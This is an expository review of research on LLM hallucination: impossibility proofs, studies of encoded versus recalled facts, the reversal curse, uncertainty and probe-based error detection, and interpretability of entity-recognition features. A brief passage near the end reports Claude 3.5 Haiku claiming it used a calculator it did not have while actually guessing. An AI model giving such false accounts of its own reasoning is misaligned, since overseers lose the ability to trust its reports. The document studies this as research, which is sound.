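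These results support the claim that some errors are unavoidable, but only for a base model that keeps imitating its training text. They also support a weaker version of the claim that errors are predictable, because a high singleton rate identifies kinds of facts that a base model will often get wrong. Finally, they show that pretraining favours guessing over not answering, regardless of how tests later score the finished assistant.

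The proof does not support the claim that all of a model's answers have equal standing because the same process produces them. It uses the model's own probabilities to classify statements as true or false. In the birthday example, this classification is correct for 90% of the test, and every error concerns a person whose birthday the training text never gave, as someone who sees errors as occasional gaps in knowledge would expect.

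### Proofs from the limits of computation

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, seek a result for every model that a computer can run, whatever its training. They define a "formal world" in which each question has exactly one correct answer, and they count any departure from that answer as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. One lists all the models and all the questions, and writes the answers in a table. Here is a small version with invented answers:

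| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **9** |
| Correct answer, by construction | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The correct answers come from adding one to each number on the diagonal, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same method works for an infinite list of models. Xu and colleagues make every model wrong infinitely often by choosing a correct answer to question n that differs from the answers of the first n models. The fifth model, for example, is wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

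Xu and colleagues' proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. It shows that for any model there is some possible truth that it gets wrong, but people's real birthdays were not chosen to contradict a model. To apply the result to the real world, they argue that the real world contains their formal one, and that a general problem solver may face any computable task. One concrete task they name is listing every string of length *n* that can be made from two letters. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, so the list eventually becomes too long for any model to produce if its running time increases only polynomially with *n*.

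Few people ask a chatbot for such a list. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't explain errors on problems that a model is able to compute, and recalling a birthday is surely one of those. They also exclude systems that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database, and accept that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also covers questions that no program can answer correctly in every case, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop running. If a model that had to answer yes or no were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could list those programs with their correct answers, and the model and the list together would settle every case. Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. A real assistant, however, could also reply that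 it can't tell.

From results like these, the paper concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The paper's own diagonal proof of infinitely many errors is flawed because the formula that matches models to questions uses each model only once, a problem the construction by Xu and colleagues avoids. Even with a sound proof, the conclusion confuses how many questions a model would get wrong with how often people ask them.

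### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every possible model is wrong infinitely often. But an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose half of all questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. Infinitely many questions are longer than 20 characters, yet together they make up only about one question in a million.

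Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, some training method can bring the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero, given enough correct training data. The proof uses a program they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores question-and-answer pairs from the training data and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question anyone is likely to ask. They conclude that where errors are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not diagonalisation.

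The objection succeeds against the computability proofs, but it provides little reassurance in practice. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the required amount of data can be huge. It grows exponentially with question length, and for questions of up to 30 characters in an alphabet of 27 symbols, their formula gives more than 10⁴⁴ training examples. They assume nothing about language or the world, so their program can't use one answer to work out another, whereas a real model can learn patterns and needs less data.

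Whether the Rote Memorizer makes errors also depends on the definition of an error. Suzuki and colleagues count its blank outputs as hallucinations unless a blank is an acceptable answer. But if its training data is correct, it never outputs a false statement, however little data it has. If only false statements count as errors, it therefore makes none, and more data only makes it more useful.

Its rate of blanks is again the missing mass, the probability that the training data didn't cover a question. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text is a fair sample of the language the model imitates, so Suzuki and colleagues misread their work when they set it aside as dealing with training data that differ from the real world. The two results are compatible. For a fixed source of text, the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and at any given size the singleton share estimates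 how much remains. The missing mass may shrink slowly, however. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of the people or things mentioned appear exactly once, even as the collection grows.

The computability proofs therefore support the claim that errors are unavoidable only in a limited sense. They don't help predict errors on everyday questions or determine whether a correct answer is incidental.

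### Conflicts within a single answer

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit that would remain even if a model had learned everything perfectly. He treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to shape the answer. An ideal answer would report the parts' knowledge truthfully, express no more confidence than they supply, draw on every relevant part and be the best answer their knowledge allows. He proves that no way of combining the parts can ensure all four properties when the parts compete to assert a fact they hold in common.

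He obtains related results for parts that output probabilities and for the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer adds up scores from its parts before converting them into probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one part alone would give the first answer 70% while another would give it 60%. Adding their scores gives that answer about 78%, more than either part would alone. The extra confidence may be justified if the parts rely on independent information, much as two witnesses can be more convincing than one, but not if they rely on the same information.

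Karpowicz notes that the size of the excess depends on how one divides the model into parts. He also notes that the theorems don't establish that the answer is false, because a correct answer can also carry too much confidence. Of the four meanings of "systematic", his result is closest to the claim that true and false outputs come from the same process, though it doesn't provide an error rate.

Karpowicz's argument does not prove that factual errors are unavoidable, as his own example shows. Someone asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. It could invent a deal that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz counts the second reply as a compromise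 because users may find it less satisfying, but that reply uses all the information the model has about the talks and contains no false statement.

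## Facts that are missing and facts that cannot be recalled

If errors are gaps in knowledge, a model should answer correctly whenever it has stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tested this with the WikiProfile benchmark, which has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Some questions include the passage that states the fact, cut off just before the answer, and others don't. A model that completes the passage correctly but gets the question wrong without it has stored the fact but can't recall it from the question alone. The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI without web search.

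### Ten questions about one fact

The table shows how the ten questions would look for the earlier example of Oasis's first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Some wordings are illustrative.

| Task | Wording | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | A paragraph about Oasis that stops at "played their first gig at" | Encoding |
| Question in context | The same paragraph, then "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" | Encoding |
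| Direct, two phrasings | "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Where did Oasis play their first show?" | Knowledge |
| Reverse, two phrasings | "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and "Who played their first show at the Boardwalk?" | Knowledge |
| Multiple choice, four versions | The direct and reverse questions, each with four possible answers | Recognition |

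Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, graded the answers. The grade for a question is

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and a model passes if the grade is above 0.5. Partly correct answers and refusals don't count either way, so a model fails a question only by giving at least as many false answers as true ones.

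A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks with thinking turned off. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions, which Calderon and colleagues asked with and without thinking.

Suppose a model completes the Oasis paragraph correctly seven times out of eight and passes both direct questions, but usually names another Manchester band when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. The fact counts as encoded but not known. If the model passes all four questions with thinking on, the fact's profile is "recall with thinking". If it still fails, the profile is "recall failure". If it had passed all four without thinking, the profile would be "direct recall".

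The other two profiles apply to facts that the model hasn't encoded. In an "encoding failure", the model can't answer questions about the fact. In "inference without encoding", it can answer them with thinking, perhaps by inferring that a Manchester band of that period probably started at a well-known Manchester club.

### What the models had stored

The results below are percentages of all facts. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest models in the study. Gemma3 is a family of smaller Google models, and 1B and 27B stand for one billion and 27 billion parameters.

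| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3 27B | Gemma3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini-3-Pro.

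The simplest version of the gap view describes Gemma3 1B well. About 86% of the facts it couldn't recall without thinking were not encoded in the model. Gemini-3-Pro, however, had encoded more than 90% of the facts it couldn't recall. On these questions, a false answer from a strong model is much more likely to involve a fact the model has stored than one it lacks.

Between Gemma3 1B and 27B, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at accessing them. However, a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the 27B model had encoded about five times as many as the 1B. The larger Gemma models recalled what they had encoded much more reliably, with direct recall rising from about 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B, 37%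 in the 12B and 47% in the 27B.

Rare facts are harder for language models to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of five points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited storage, but for the strongest models, limited storage now explains only a small part of the gap between rare and popular facts.

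This doesn't contradict the proof that a base model will make errors about birthdays its training text never gave. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages because developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia. Even their rare facts were prominent enough for an encyclopaedia, so the 95–98% figures don't measure how many obscure clerks' birthplaces a model has stored. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other sources.

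### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. This difference alone can produce a gap between the two rates that has nothing to do with recall. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time and all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time, a gap of 33 points.

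Real results aren't independent, because a model that can answer one question about Oasis is likely to be able to answer the others. The artificial part of the gap must therefore be smaller than in this example, but it isn't zero. Calderon and colleagues defend the strict rule because they think knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. This is reasonable, since we would doubt that someone knew where Oasis first played if their answer depended on how we asked.

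GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only about 65%. Leaving out the reverse questions therefore roughly halves its failures, from 35% of encoded facts to 17%. Requiring two passes instead of one still accounts for some of the remaining 17%. A separate test found no significant effect of phrasing, so most of the difference probably comes from the direction of the question and the missing passage.

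The encoding tasks may also be too easy, because a model might guess the right answer from the passage, typically about 100 words long, without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro to remove guessable cases, such as an airline based in "Johannesburg, South Africa", where the city reveals the country. Gemma3 1B scored 14%, which suggests that the remaining cases aren't easy to guess, although a stronger model would guess better.

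Other choices affect the result less. When the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. Another grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the original on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers. The finding that strong models often fail to recall facts they have stored seems secure, but the exact size of the gap depends on the definitions.

### Reversed questions

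The difficulty with reversed questions was already known. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained existing models on statements about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". This was one of 30 facts that each appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name first. Another 30 facts were always written with the description first.

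The largest model, a version of GPT-3, learned the facts only in the order it had seen. After training with the description first, it gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. After training with the name first, it gave the right description 50% of the time and never the right name. When given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set. More data, different models and extra examples of facts stated in both orders didn't help.

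Next-token prediction makes this result less surprising. A person who learns the Barrington sentence can use it in both directions, but training a model on it raises the probability of the film title after her name without directly raising the probability of her name after the title.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. When asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it answered correctly 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had identified and asked it to name each parent's child. It was right in 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts GPT-4 saw in which order. OpenAI might also have trained it to avoid identifying private individuals. But Llama-1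 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

Models can easily reverse the original sentence when it appears in the prompt. They can therefore make the inference, but they have difficulty when they must recall the fact from their parameters.

The training method matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reports that on one reversal test, GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. They report much better results on reversed questions. They also explain that more text alone doesn't solve the problem because a few people and things get most of the mentions while a huge number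 get very few, so many facts will still appear in only one order.

Calderon and colleagues found a smaller effect in current models. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers conclude that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

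The multiple-choice results don't quite establish this. A printed phone book is sorted by name, so finding the owner of a number could take days. If someone suggests four possible owners, however, you can look up each name and compare the numbers. Similarly, when the options include Oasis, a model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. It could then pick the right band without any association from the club to the band.

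In either case, the information is there, just as the phone book contains the owner's entry. Someone who holds the gap view could reply that "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" and "the band that first played at the Boardwalk was Oasis" are separate items for a language model, and that one is missing. This would keep the gap view consistent, but it would also mean that the model's knowledge consists of which words follow which others, which is close to how the other side of the dispute describes it.

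### Answers that a model never gives

WikiProfile infers what a model has stored from what the model writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for stored knowledge in the model's internal computations. It calls knowledge "hidden" if right and wrong answers can be told apart better from these computations than from the model's output probabilities.

Their measure uses a list of possible answers to a question. It pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and counts the pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

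K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs

The score can come from the probability that the model would generate the answer, or from the probability that it would output "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and answer. They trained the probe on questions that were not in the test.

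One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list of answers contained two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 3/8. The "True" score ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

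The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Across three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies widely between models.

Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, none of the 1,000 was correct, yet when the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. "Volvo Buses" never appeared among Gemma's 1,000 answers to the B58 question, although the shorter "Volvo" did. Asking repeatedly and choosing the best answer can't help in such cases. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct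 answer had always been on the list.

A probe can also pick up shallow clues, such as the word "Volvo" in the question. One such shortcut is to favour likely answers, but the training procedure makes this improbable. The correct examples were the answers the model itself preferred, so a probe that relied on this shortcut would have ranked a never-generated answer low. However, the three models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test larger ones because of the cost.

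Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge and the recall failures they describe may be the same thing. A model might be able to state a fact that seems accessible only from its internals if it is given the right context, as it does when completing the original passage.

### How thinking helps a model recall a fact

Thinking before answering can also help a model recall a fact it has encoded. In models trained to do this, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The benefit was largest where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from nine points to two.

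With thinking, the models trained to think gave the right answer in a larger share of their eight attempts. More varied answers alone can't explain this, because they would make at least one right answer more likely by chance but should not make the model more consistent. In the Gemma3 models from 4B upwards, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, more questions got at least one right answer but fewer got right answers consistently. The improvement in recall may therefore depend on training.

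The recovery rate is somewhat inflated. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as recovered if the model knows it only with thinking, but they don't subtract the facts the model loses when thinking is on. Some facts near the pass mark will also have moved above it by chance.

Thinking helps language models even with questions that require no reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose thinking they could turn on and off, and found two mechanisms.

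The first is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens before the answer mean more computation, regardless of their content. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this meaningless filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

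One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its thinking contained only the question restated and a plan to search. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with a single "Let me think."

The second mechanism depends on what the thinking contains. Without thinking, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from this thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced these facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king instead. They call this effect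 factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

Priming may also help explain the improvement on reverse questions. Gekhman and colleagues observed that the models' thinking often lists candidate answers. Once a model has written "Oasis" as a candidate, it can recall the club from the band's name, just as it can when given a list of options.

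The two mechanisms overlap, and their relative importance depends on the measure. With ordinary thinking, the model's accuracy was 27.9% on the first set and 56.9% on the second. If these figures are comparable with the earlier ones, meaningless filler provides most of the gain when the model answers only once. But when the researchers counted a question as correct if any of up to 100 answers was right, filler helped less than ordinary thinking, and a list of recalled facts made up most of the difference. On the second set, replacing the model's thinking with such a list worked as well as the full thinking.

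A model can also write false statements while thinking, which make a wrong final answer more likely. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the statements in each piece of thinking. On the first set, 41.4% of the final answers were correct when all the statements were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the thinking and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. A model may therefore recall a stored fact in one attempt and miss it in the next because of a false statement it wrote while thinking.

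## Whether the model's internal states separate knowing from guessing

The probe that ranked "Volvo" above "BMW" suggests that a language model's internal states differ between true and false answers, which they would not if the model produced both in exactly the same way. But the probe compared several answers to the same question. A user usually has just one answer and wants to know whether to trust it.

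Researchers usually report the quality of such a signal as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). As in the Volvo example, this is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, but the two answers can belong to different questions. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Asking the model about its own answer

The simplest approach is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training. After a model answered a question, they asked it whether its answer was true. They call the probability it gave to "true" P(True).

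Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically stayed close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration. On short questions, showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. In one illustration, the model judges whether "James Monroe" is the correct answer for the third US president after seeing a list that includes Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson.

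Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would be correct. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions.

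| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to story completion. On unfamiliar tasks, the predictions were also badly calibrated and mostly too low.

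P(IK) could predict the model's success without any self-knowledge. Someone who had never used the model could guess that it would do better on Marie Curie than on a Kentish parish clerk, because one question is harder. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This suggests P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but general difficulty could still account for much of its accuracy.

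### Agreement among repeated answers

Repeated samples agree for Curie and vary for Harcastle. But a model can word one answer in many ways, so counting each wording as a different answer overstates its uncertainty. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much the answers vary in meaning.

Their software samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the share of answers in a group serves as its probability, p, and the semantic entropy is

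SE = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum covers all the groups. It is zero if every answer means the same thing. Here are ten invented answers to each question:

| Question | Answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Curie born? | "Warsaw" (5), "In Warsaw" (3), "She was born in Warsaw" (2) | 1.49 | 0 |
| Where was Harcastle born? | "Canterbury" (3), "Maidstone" (2), "London" (2), "Dover", "Rochester", "Ashford" (1 each) | 2.45 | 2.45 |

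The Curie answers use three wordings but form one group with a probability of 1, so their semantic entropy is zero. The Harcastle answers form six groups.

The grouping can fail. When LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, the software treated these as different answers because the year doesn't imply the day, so it wrongly predicted an arbitrary error.

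Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.691, P(True) scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's final internal state scored 0.687. Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer texts by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim might answer, then compared the claim with new answers from GPT-4. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

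Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary between samples, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. If the training text repeats a common misconception, a model may state it every time, and the entropy will be low. They nevertheless conclude that confabulations are a main category of error, because the trained classifier did worse than semantic entropy even though it could also detect other errors. But the classifier may have been weak, and researchers have since extracted more information from a model's internal state by reading it at a different point.

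### Probes for correct answers

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared probes trained on the activations of different tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the answer is "Hartford", but earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of the response or the prompt. The table shows the AUROC of several methods on trivia questions, for versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions.

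| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the response | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question works before the model has written anything. It may detect that the model has a relevant fact, or only that the question is easy. The probe at the exact answer does better, so the activations also contain information about the answer itself. Its advantage over the model's ordinary token scores is modest on trivia, particularly for Llama, but much larger on a test of what pronouns refer to, where Llama's token scores reached 0.61 and the probe reached 0.93.

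Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the errors by how the answers varied. A probe trained on the model's activations could identify the questions that drew many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but its AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Stable errors are therefore hard to detect from the model's activations as well as from repeated samples.

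The probes also did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of question. The researchers trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but they rarely beat the token scores, which need no training. Transfer worked better between similar tasks, such as different collections of factual questions. Even these results overstate how well the probes transferred, because a probe that ranked answers backwards on a new dataset counted as a success, although someone using it on new questions wouldn't know to reverse it.

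Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill, and no universal one. They cite a 2024 paper by Levinstein and Herrmann among the earlier mixed results on transfer.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examines where the signal comes from in factual question answering. It proposes that some of the information flows from the question to the answer, while some comes from the answer alone. To test this, the researchers blocked the flow from key words in the question and measured how the probe's predictions changed. They used 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 models built for reasoning. If the answer alone is sometimes enough, a probe may be responding to how plausible the answer looks rather than to whether the model recalled it.

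### Features for familiar names

An accurate probe shows that a model contains information about correctness, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the activations and observing how the model's behavior changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did so with Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a list of activations, x, into a sum of a few recognisable parts:

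x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature. Each a is the strength of that feature for the current text, and most of these strengths are zero. The last term, b, is a constant.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then looked across all four subjects for features that were active on one group and not the other. They found one feature that responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another that responds to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

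To test whether the model uses a feature, the researchers added a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced how often it declined. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, although on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The researchers used random features as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

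The unknown-name feature also changes how the model looks up facts. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts about a person from the name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the feature made these heads copy less from the name, even when the model knew the person.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before post-training had taught it to decline questions. Training the model only to predict text was therefore enough to make it process familiar and unfamiliar names differently. This is evidence against the strongest form of the same-process argument, even though the model is predicting the next token in both cases.

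A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about its bearer. In a separate test on an earlier model, Gemma 2B, the researchers looked for a feature that separated right answers from wrong ones. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation".

### How recognising a name can produce a false answer

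Researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism through Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in 2025 in Transformer Circuits Thread. Their method estimates which features activate or suppress which others for a given prompt. They compared a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays with one about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The account has four steps:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
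2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.
4. With the default suppressed, the model gives an answer. For Jordan, it is "Basketball".

For Batkin, nothing triggers the third step, and the model begins to apologize. To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

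A false answer can result when features for known names and answers wrongly suppress the model's default, which is to decline to answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. For Karpathy, some of these features were weakly active and suppressed the default. The model then chose a plausible paper in his field, which didn't require knowing one he had written. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

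The Karpathy error fits the gap view in one respect, because the model didn't produce a fact it needed. But a missing fact doesn't explain why the model answered about Karpathy and not about Batson. The difference came from a check that responded to the person's name instead of the information the question asked for. This kind of error is most likely for well-known people whose details are obscure, and a developer could make it less common by improving the check without adding any facts.

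The evidence for the full account is limited. Anthropic's researchers had to change the features by much more than they normally vary to get these results. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, in one model and on a handful of prompts.

Transformer Circuits Thread also applies Frankfurt's term to some outputs but not others. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku computed it from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning described. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, its output described using a calculator it didn't have, and its internal computation looked like a guess. The article calls the second case bullshitting. In this sense, researchers can tell whether a model is bullshitting by examining how it reached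 a particular answer, whereas Hicks and colleagues apply the term to all of a model's answers.

### Errors made with high certainty

Detection methods based on uncertainty assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it has the right answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again after a new introduction. In one version, the user writes in a childlike tone and asks for help with a school project. In another, two students take a test that they only need to pass. When the model now gave a wrong answer, the researchers measured its certainty using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one, and semantic entropy.

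Even when the threshold between certain and uncertain answers was set where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. In Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty on errors was at least as high in Gemma 2 27B as in the 9B model.

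These percentages are shares of the model's errors on questions it could otherwise answer, not of all its answers. One of the introductions may also invite mistakes, because a model continuing a text about Bob, who only needs half marks, could be predicting what a mediocre student would write. That doesn't explain the errors with the childlike version, which contains no such student.

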